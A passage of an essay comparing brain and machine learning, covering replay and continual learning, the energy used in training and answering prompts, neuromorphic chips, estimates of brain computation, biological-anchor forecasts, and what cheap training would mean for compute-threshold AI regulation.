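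Replay isn't always worthwhile. *ReFlow* (2026) reports that an earlier replay method, RePO, sometimes beat GRPO but lengthened training by about 15 per cent. Replay also benefits language models differently from Atari agents. Language models write their own attempts, so reusing one mostly saves the computation of writing another. It saves outside data only where practice tasks are scarce, or where each attempt involves something slow or expensive, such as a laboratory test.

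Learned world models are rare in this kind of training for a related reason. When a model practises programming, the developer can run its code, which takes less computation and is more accurate than predicting the result. A learned model would be more useful for practising negotiation or therapy, where real attempts are slow and involve people. Developers already use language models to simulate users, but nobody has shown that these simulations are accurate enough to teach a whole profession.

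### Moving what a model has read into its parameters

To learn continually, a language model has to retain what it picks up in context. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT (2025) trained a model to write its own study notes on a passage and then update its parameters with them. Without the passage in its context, the model answered 47 per cent of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. But as it learned new passages, it forgot earlier ones.

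Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that models lost less of their old skills when they learned a new one through reinforcement learning than when they imitated worked examples, even when both methods taught the new skill equally well. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so its behaviour changes less. Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) applied this to learning from demonstrations. One copy of the model is given a demonstration and acts as teacher, while a second copy makes attempts without the demonstration and learns from the teacher's corrections.

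Behrouz and colleagues at Google (2025) changed the network itself so that different parts update at different rates, an approach they call nested learning. Some parts adapt to the current input while others change slowly, much like the fast and slow learners in McClelland and colleagues' theory of the brain. The Google team's test model, Hope, had up to 1.3 billion parameters and did better than a standard transformer of the same size at predicting text and finding facts in long inputs. Those tests did not cover months of learning on the job.

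A model can also use idle time without changing its parameters. Lin and colleagues (2025) had models study a document before anyone asked about it and write down conclusions that might be useful. The models then needed about a fifth as much computation to answer mathematics questions equally well. The method, called "sleep-time compute", also makes answers faster, but it is more like preparing for a meeting than like memory consolidation, because the model retains nothing once the notes are gone.

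Some companies update models from daily use. The software company Cursor said in September 2025 that it was retraining, several times a day, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, based on which suggestions users accepted. The model then made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28 per cent more of them. But the system handled over 400 million requests a day and produced one model for everybody. It doesn't learn one firm's habits from a few corrections the way a new employee would. The memory features in chatbots such as ChatGPT are more personal, but they mainly save text and put it back into later conversations.

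### Whether imagined games count as experience

Knoche sees offline learning as the natural way to get a lot of training from a few real interactions, though it takes more computation. Byrnes thinks this changes what is being measured. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, which played about 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 games with a real simulator to learn the rules and had played the rest "in its head", he would find that interesting but would still regard the 40 million games as an important fact about how it learns.

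Byrnes is right that a person couldn't learn this way, because 40 million games at one minute each would take 76 years without a break. The imagined games clearly matter if the question is whether a machine learns chess by the same method as a person.

Imagined steps are a poor measure of how much data an agent uses. Wang and colleagues compared EfficientZero V2 with another agent, TD-MPC2, on 20 simulated movement tasks. Both had the same amount of real experience and scored about the same, 723 and 741 out of 1,000. But TD-MPC2 imagined 9,216 states before each move, while EfficientZero V2 imagined 32. This difference is better described as one of computation than of data. Counting imagined steps as data would mean that TD-MPC2 needed nearly 300 times as much data to reach about the same score. Imagined experience can reveal consequences of what an agent already knows, but it adds no new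 information about the world.

By that measure, the savings are real. DQN had 38 days of play per game, about 450 times as much as EfficientZero V2. Replay, planning and better network designs account for much of the difference. No method of reusing text saves nearly as much. But these savings come from small games with frequent rewards, and evidence from driving suggests they may not generalise. Knoche notes that Waymo and Tesla already train their software inside learned world models, yet their fleets have still driven very long distances. The cars' small computers may explain this, but practice in a world model clearly wasn't enough on its own.

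The experiments also can't show that brains get their efficiency this way. When a reader asked Byrnes whether people might run many fast simulations without noticing, he said he didn't find that plausible. A rough estimate for replay in sleep supports his view. If a brain replayed experience at its original speed for eight hours, it would cover only half of a 16-hour day, while BBF trains on each moment about 256 times. A brain could concentrate on the few events that matter, but it would still have to learn much more from each replay than these machines do.

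## How much energy and computation a brain uses

A human brain runs on about 20 watts throughout life, while training a frontier model can take as much electricity as a large power station produces in two weeks. People who think brains learn by a better method often cite this gap, but its size depends heavily on what we count, and part of it comes from the hardware rather than the learning method.

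### An upbringing and a training run

A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years, roughly the electricity an average American household uses in four months. The brain also needs a body to keep it alive, and a body running at about 100 watts uses about 17.5 megawatt-hours in the same time.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours, or 310,000 megawatt-hours, to train Grok 4. The calculation starts with the hours that Nvidia H100 chips spent on the job:

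246 million hours × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 gigawatt-hours

An H100 draws at most 700 watts. The factor of 2.03 accounts for the rest of the computing equipment, 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and 0.75 for an average draw below the peak. The number of chip-hours is the least certain number in the estimate, because Epoch inferred it largely from xAI's public statements, which were often vague.

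Smaller models take much less energy to train. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss family of open models, gives roughly 5 gigawatt-hours for pretraining the first version, which is what 1,400 brains use in 20 years. This figure covers only the processor modules, not other equipment or cooling. Counted the same way, Grok 4's total would be about 130 gigawatt-hours instead of 310.

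What we count for the person matters even more. The third row of the table uses an estimate by Heller and Keoleian (2000) that the American food system consumes about seven units of energy for every unit of food energy it delivers. The last row is total US energy use per person, including heating, transport and industry.

| Energy counted for one person over 20 years | Megawatt-hours | People who would use as much as Grok 4's training |
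|---|---|---|
| The brain | 3.5 | 88,000 |
| The whole body | 17.5 | 18,000 |
| Producing and delivering the food | 130 | 2,400 |
| Everything an average American uses | 1,600 | 190 |

The last row is a little unfair to the person, because the person's figure includes fuel burned in power stations, while Grok 4's covers only electricity. Generating that much electricity from gas takes about twice as much energy in fuel, which would raise the equivalent number of people from 190 to nearly 400.

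The figure for Grok 4 also leaves out the experiments and failed attempts before the final run. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) reports that final training runs used less than a quarter of the research computation at each of three companies, including OpenAI. If xAI was similar, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 gigawatt-hours. *A Full Accounting of Models' GPU Use* describes a study by Morrison, Smith and Strubell, who found that development took 82 per cent of the chip time for another model family.

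### Altman's comparison

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this comparison to defend AI's energy use at an event held by the newspaper The Indian Express in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026), his interviewer, Anant Goenka, mentioned claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several phone charges. Altman replied that a query uses far less, as Business Today (2026) also reported. He complained that people compare the energy for training a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question.

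Sam Altman said, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," referring to 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He added that producing a person had also taken the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thinks the fair comparison is between the energy a trained model and a trained person use to answer the same question, and that AI has "probably" already caught up by that measure.

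The remark annoyed many people. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, answered that he did not want technology equated with human beings. TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient* called the response bizarre. Vembu's objection is moral, and Altman could be right about the energy but wrong to talk about raising children as a cost of production.

The appeal to evolution is a weak argument about energy, because a language model learns from what people wrote and so benefits from the same history. If those 100 billion people lived for an average of 30 years at 100 watts, they used enough energy to train Grok 4 more than eight million times. Anyone who includes that energy in a person's total should include it in the model's too.

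His comparison of trained people with trained models is more reasonable, and we can check it.

### The energy of one answer

The best measurement comes from *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which recorded the power use of the machines behind Google's Gemini assistant. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, including processors, memory, cooling and idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, but not training. The active AI chips alone used 0.10 watt-hours.

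*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same parts of the system. The table combines Bahi's typical values with Google's and shows how long the same energy could sustain a person.

| Task | Watt-hours | Range | Brain time at 20 watts | Body time at 100 watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Not given | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |
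| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16 to 0.99 | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer after long reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1 to 34 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Task delegated to a coding agent | 150 | 60 to 290 | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

Altman is probably right about short answers, because most people would need more than a minute to write a few good paragraphs. He also seems to be right about many reasoning answers, such as a solution to a hard mathematics problem that would take a person an hour. A phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, enough for roughly 40 short answers.

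The result for coding agents is much less clear. An agent calls the model many times, and each call processes a growing record of the agent's work. For a task that would take a programmer a full day, the agent uses about as much energy as the programmer's brain and less than the whole body, but for an hour-long task it uses more than either. These comparisons rely on Bahi's figure of 150 watt-hours, a single estimate from one person's usage records, so the true figure could be quite different.

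The energy used per token also depends on how busy the computer is. A chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory to produce each token, but one fetch can serve many users at once. An agent working alone doesn't share these fetches, and it leaves the chip waiting while other software runs. In tests described in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), an agent taking one step at a time used 63 times as much energy per token as a fully loaded system.

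A machine can use far more energy than a brain on unfamiliar problems. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $340 a game. Even if only 1 per cent of that paid for electricity, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, each game used 34 kilowatt-hours. That is nearly 14,000 times the 2.5 watt-hours or so that a person's brain uses during a typical attempt. So Altman's claim does not hold for the kind of task that best tests learning.

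We can also count the energy that went into training the model and raising the person. Ostrovsky estimates that a reply to a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is still less than a brain uses in two minutes, because the development energy is divided among so many users. Spreading the 17.5 megawatt-hours of a person's upbringing over a career of 80,000 working hours adds 220 watt-hours to each hour, on top of the 100 that the body uses. By this count, the coding agent's 150 watt-hours equal the energy for only 28 minutes of a programmer's work.

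AI companies' models now use much less energy to answer prompts. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google cut the energy for the median prompt 33-fold in one year. But these savings apply to using trained models, and they don't make the way models learn more like the way a brain does.

### Why brains use so little energy

Nerve cells communicate through spikes, brief electrical pulses that a cell sends when its combined inputs pass a threshold. Riaz explains in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* that this saves energy because a cell uses most of its energy only when it has something to signal. Most cells are quiet at any moment. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough energy for perhaps fewer than 1 per cent of its cells to be substantially active at once.

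An ordinary chip calculates at a fixed rhythm, billions of times a second, whether or not the input has changed. A standard neural network uses every parameter to process every token. Newer language models use only some of their parameters at each step. Kimi K3 activates about 4 per cent, but the chip still does dense arithmetic with all the active ones.

Brains also store and process information in the same place. A synapse's strength stores information and determines how strongly the next signal affects the receiving cell. A computer keeps its parameters in memory and has to move them to a processor to use them. Mark Horowitz of Stanford estimated in 2014 that fetching a number from a computer's main memory took over 100 times as much energy as multiplying it. Chips have improved since then, but moving data still uses a large share of their energy.

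A brain could use the same learning rule as an artificial network and still need far less energy because its hardware is different. Tononi and Cirelli hypothesize that sleep weakens synapses, which would also save energy, though this concerns upkeep more than learning.

### What brain-inspired chips have achieved

Neuromorphic chips copy some of these features by placing memory beside the processing circuits, computing only when a signal arrives, or both. They have done best on small tasks in which little changes from moment to moment.

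In 2019, Blouw and colleagues tested Intel's Loihi, a chip that communicates in spikes, on recognising a spoken keyword. It used about a hundredth of the energy per decision that a desktop graphics card did and was nearly as accurate. However, the chips handled one recording at a time, which suits Loihi but wastes most of a graphics card's capacity. Davies and colleagues (2021) surveyed Loihi results and found large savings on some brain-like networks but little or no benefit on conventional ones.

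Event cameras work in a similar way, with each pixel sending a signal only when the light reaching it changes. Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2024) used one with an ordinary camera, which took 20 frames a second, to detect cars and pedestrians. The system reacted as quickly as a camera taking 5,000 frames a second would, but produced about as much data as one taking 45.

IBM's NorthPole chip does not use spikes, but it stores a network's parameters on the chip, next to the circuits that use them. On a standard image-recognition test in 2023, it processed 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a graphics chip made with similar manufacturing technology. IBM later ran a 3-billion-parameter language model across 16 of these chips and reported about 73 times the energy efficiency of the graphics chip closest in speed, though graphics chips become more efficient when speed matters less.

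Spiking hardware has produced more modest results with language models. In 2025, Abreu and colleagues adapted a model with 370 million parameters to Intel's Loihi 2 chip. In preliminary results, it used about half as much energy as a comparable transformer on a small graphics processor and ran up to three times as fast. Kimi K3 has more than 7,000 times as many parameters as this model.

Even the largest neuromorphic system is far less efficient than a brain. Intel's Hala Point (2024) has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts, about 10,000 times as much power per neuron as a brain. Its neurons are simpler than real ones but can run up to 20 times as fast.

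None of these projects trained a frontier language model. Riaz expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside graphics chips rather than replace them, in sensors and other devices that need very little power. BrainChip, an Australian company, already sells a processor for such uses. The results support the idea that computers can save a lot of energy by imitating the brain's hardware, but so far mainly when running a trained network rather than training one.

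### How much computation the brain performs

A brain's energy use is easier to measure than its computation. A brain doesn't do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so we estimate its computation as the number of FLOP a computer would need to do the same job.

The best-known attempt is by the philosopher Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. His main method estimates how much computation it would take to model the signals passing through the brain's synapses:

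synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

If a brain has 10^14 synapses, each synapse receives one signal every ten seconds, and each signal counts as one operation, the brain performs 10^13 FLOP a second. With 10^15 synapses, one signal a second at each, and 100 operations per signal, the total is 10^17 FLOP a second. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP a second was more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software.

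Carlsmith also checked this range in other ways, such as scaling up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take a billion calculations a second, and multiplied this by 100,000 to cover the whole brain. The result, 10^14 calculations a second, is within Carlsmith's range, but the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain.

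Another check uses Landauer's principle, a physical limit under which erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts therefore can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith estimated a less than 10 per cent chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP a second.

Other estimates vary enormously. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has said that simulating the brain molecule by molecule would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP a second. That is a different goal from matching what a brain does, which a program could do without reproducing all the brain's chemistry. Carlsmith compares estimating the computation needed to match a brain to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying a steel one. A sound estimate can show that some number of bricks is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

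Neuroscience also gives limited help. Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated computer chip whose design they already knew. The methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processed information.

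### Hardware or learning method

At 10^15 FLOP a second, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 20 years. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 800 times as much, and used 88,000 times as much energy as the brain. Each operation in training therefore used about 110 times as much energy as one in the brain. Both the 800 and the 110 depend on which of Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computation we use.

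| FLOP per second in the brain | FLOP in 20 years | Grok 4's computation, compared with the brain's | Energy per operation, compared with the brain's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6 × 10^21 | 79,000 times as much | About the same |
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 | 800 times as much | 110 times as much |
| 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | 8 times as much | 11,000 times as much |

If the bottom row is right, most of the energy gap comes from the brain's hardware, and today's models learn with only about eight times as much computation as a brain. If the top row is right, nearly all of the gap comes from the models using more computation, because today's chips already match the brain's energy efficiency. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain's hardware is roughly 30 to 3,000 times more efficient, but that estimate assumes the brain performs 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP a second, so it can't show which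 row is right.

A hardware gap would close as chips improve. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware becomes roughly 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a 110-fold gap would close in about 14 years without any change in how models learn.

The middle row also helps explain how a brain could need so little language. At the rate in Patel's word count, a person hears and reads about 310 million tokens in 20 years. Dividing the brain's computation over that time by the number of tokens gives 2 × 10^15 FLOP per token. Training Kimi K3 takes about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter, so the brain does about 3,000 times as much computation per token. The comparison is crude, because most of the brain's computation goes to seeing, moving and other work, but it fits Knoche's argument that a brain needs less data because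 it does a lot of computation with each experience.

### Forecasts based on the brain

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work to forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system capable of this, then worked out when a developer could afford it. She called her estimates biological anchors.

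Cotra's lowest estimate, the lifetime anchor, was the computation a brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this is 10^24 FLOP. For the highest, the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that developers would have to repeat the search that produced the human brain. Multiplying the activity of all nervous systems alive at a typical moment by about a billion years gave roughly 10^41 FLOP.

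She gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent of the weight and the evolution anchor 10 per cent. She gave most of the rest to estimates in between, based on how much data a neural network as powerful as a brain might need. Together, the weighted estimates implied about even odds of such AI by around 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone, attacked the whole approach in 2021. He argued that the resources a brain or evolution uses don't determine what a machine needs, because a machine would use them differently. In his view, the computation required falls as researchers learn more about building minds. He pointed out that Moravec had used a similar calculation in 1988 to predict human-level computers by 2010.

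Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were meant to set rough limits on the forecast, not to identify the year. For example, if developers can already afford as much computation as evolution used, a lack of computation is unlikely to be holding them back.

Taken literally, the lifetime anchor has proved wrong for current methods. GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 20 times the anchor, and Grok 4 took 500 times the anchor, but neither could do everything an educated adult can. The evolution anchor is still untested because it is 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4.

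Cotra also came to think her overall forecast was too late, and in 2022 she moved her even-odds date to 2040. It may have been late partly because she assumed better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for language models had halved about every eight months. This supports Yudkowsky's point that better knowledge can reduce the computation a system needs, although it doesn't show how far.

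Progress has also been too uneven for a single computation threshold to define a "human-level" system. Models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but new employees still learn some jobs more easily than models do.

### Training on a gaming card

Byrnes accepts that brains are informative but thinks matching one could take much less computation than most people expect. In a 2023 essay on hardware, he guessed that about 10^14 FLOP a second would probably be enough to run a human-level system at human speed. A good gaming graphics card can do that, and he suspects one card could be enough for training too.

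He argues that simulating every synapse is a wasteful way to run the brain's algorithm. By analogy, a computer can multiply two numbers in one operation, but it would need millions to simulate all the transistors in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Nerve cells are slow and unreliable, so the brain may need many of them to do something a chip does easily. If researchers understood what groups of cells compute, they could program those computations directly.

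If a brain performs 10^14 FLOP a second, it performs 6 × 10^22 FLOP over 20 years, one 8,000th of the computation used to train Grok 4. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a leading gaming card released in 2025, can perform about 2 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision commonly used to train networks. One card would need about ten years to match the brain's 20 years of computation, even at perfect efficiency. Training a system with that much computation in five weeks would take about 100 cards, or fewer if the system could learn from less than 20 years of experience. A large data centre has far more chips than that, in the hundreds of thousands.

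Memory is a bigger difficulty. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, while storing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 100 terabytes. Byrnes has to assume that what a person learns can fit into far less space than the brain uses to store it. Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory is plentiful, although he warns that memory and the speed of moving data often limit brain simulations more than arithmetic does.

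Nobody has built the kind of system Byrnes describes, so his guess is untested. Researchers at Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on one gaming card matched the best models of about a year earlier. But developers trained those small models in data centres, sometimes on answers from larger models. The finding supports the idea that a capable system can run on modest hardware, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone can train one on such hardware, which is the possibility Knoche rejects.

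### What cheap training would mean for regulation

Several laws use computation to decide which AI systems need the most oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The United States has also restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times.

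These limits make sense while the most capable models need data centres that governments can see and only a few companies can afford. But a machine that learned with as much computation as a brain uses, by Carlsmith's middle estimate, would need 6 × 10^23 FLOP for training, about a sixteenth of the EU threshold. By Byrnes's figure, it would need less than a hundredth of the threshold.

Regulators could lower the thresholds, but the rules would then cover many ordinary models, most of them harmless. Tracking chips would be even harder, because millions of people own gaming cards. The EU can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities, but somebody has to know the model exists before they can test it. If the important ingredient is an algorithm, controlling it may mean keeping research secret, and a short program is much easier to copy than a data centre.

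Large computers would still matter even with an efficient algorithm. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in 2023 that efficiency gains give more people access to a given capability but also let the biggest developers build more capable systems with the computers they have. The largest companies would therefore probably develop dangerous new capabilities first, which could give governments some time to prepare before everyone else caught up. This is less reassuring if a small group discovers the algorithm, as Byrnes fears, because that group could develop a dangerous capability before any large company knew how.

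Computation would still limit how many copies anyone could run. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, so at Carlsmith's middle estimate it could run one human-level system at human speed. A data centre with 200,000 H100s could run 200,000 such systems, while someone at home would need about five RTX 5090 cards to run one. Limits on chips could therefore still restrict how much work these systems do, even if they could no longer prevent someone from training one.
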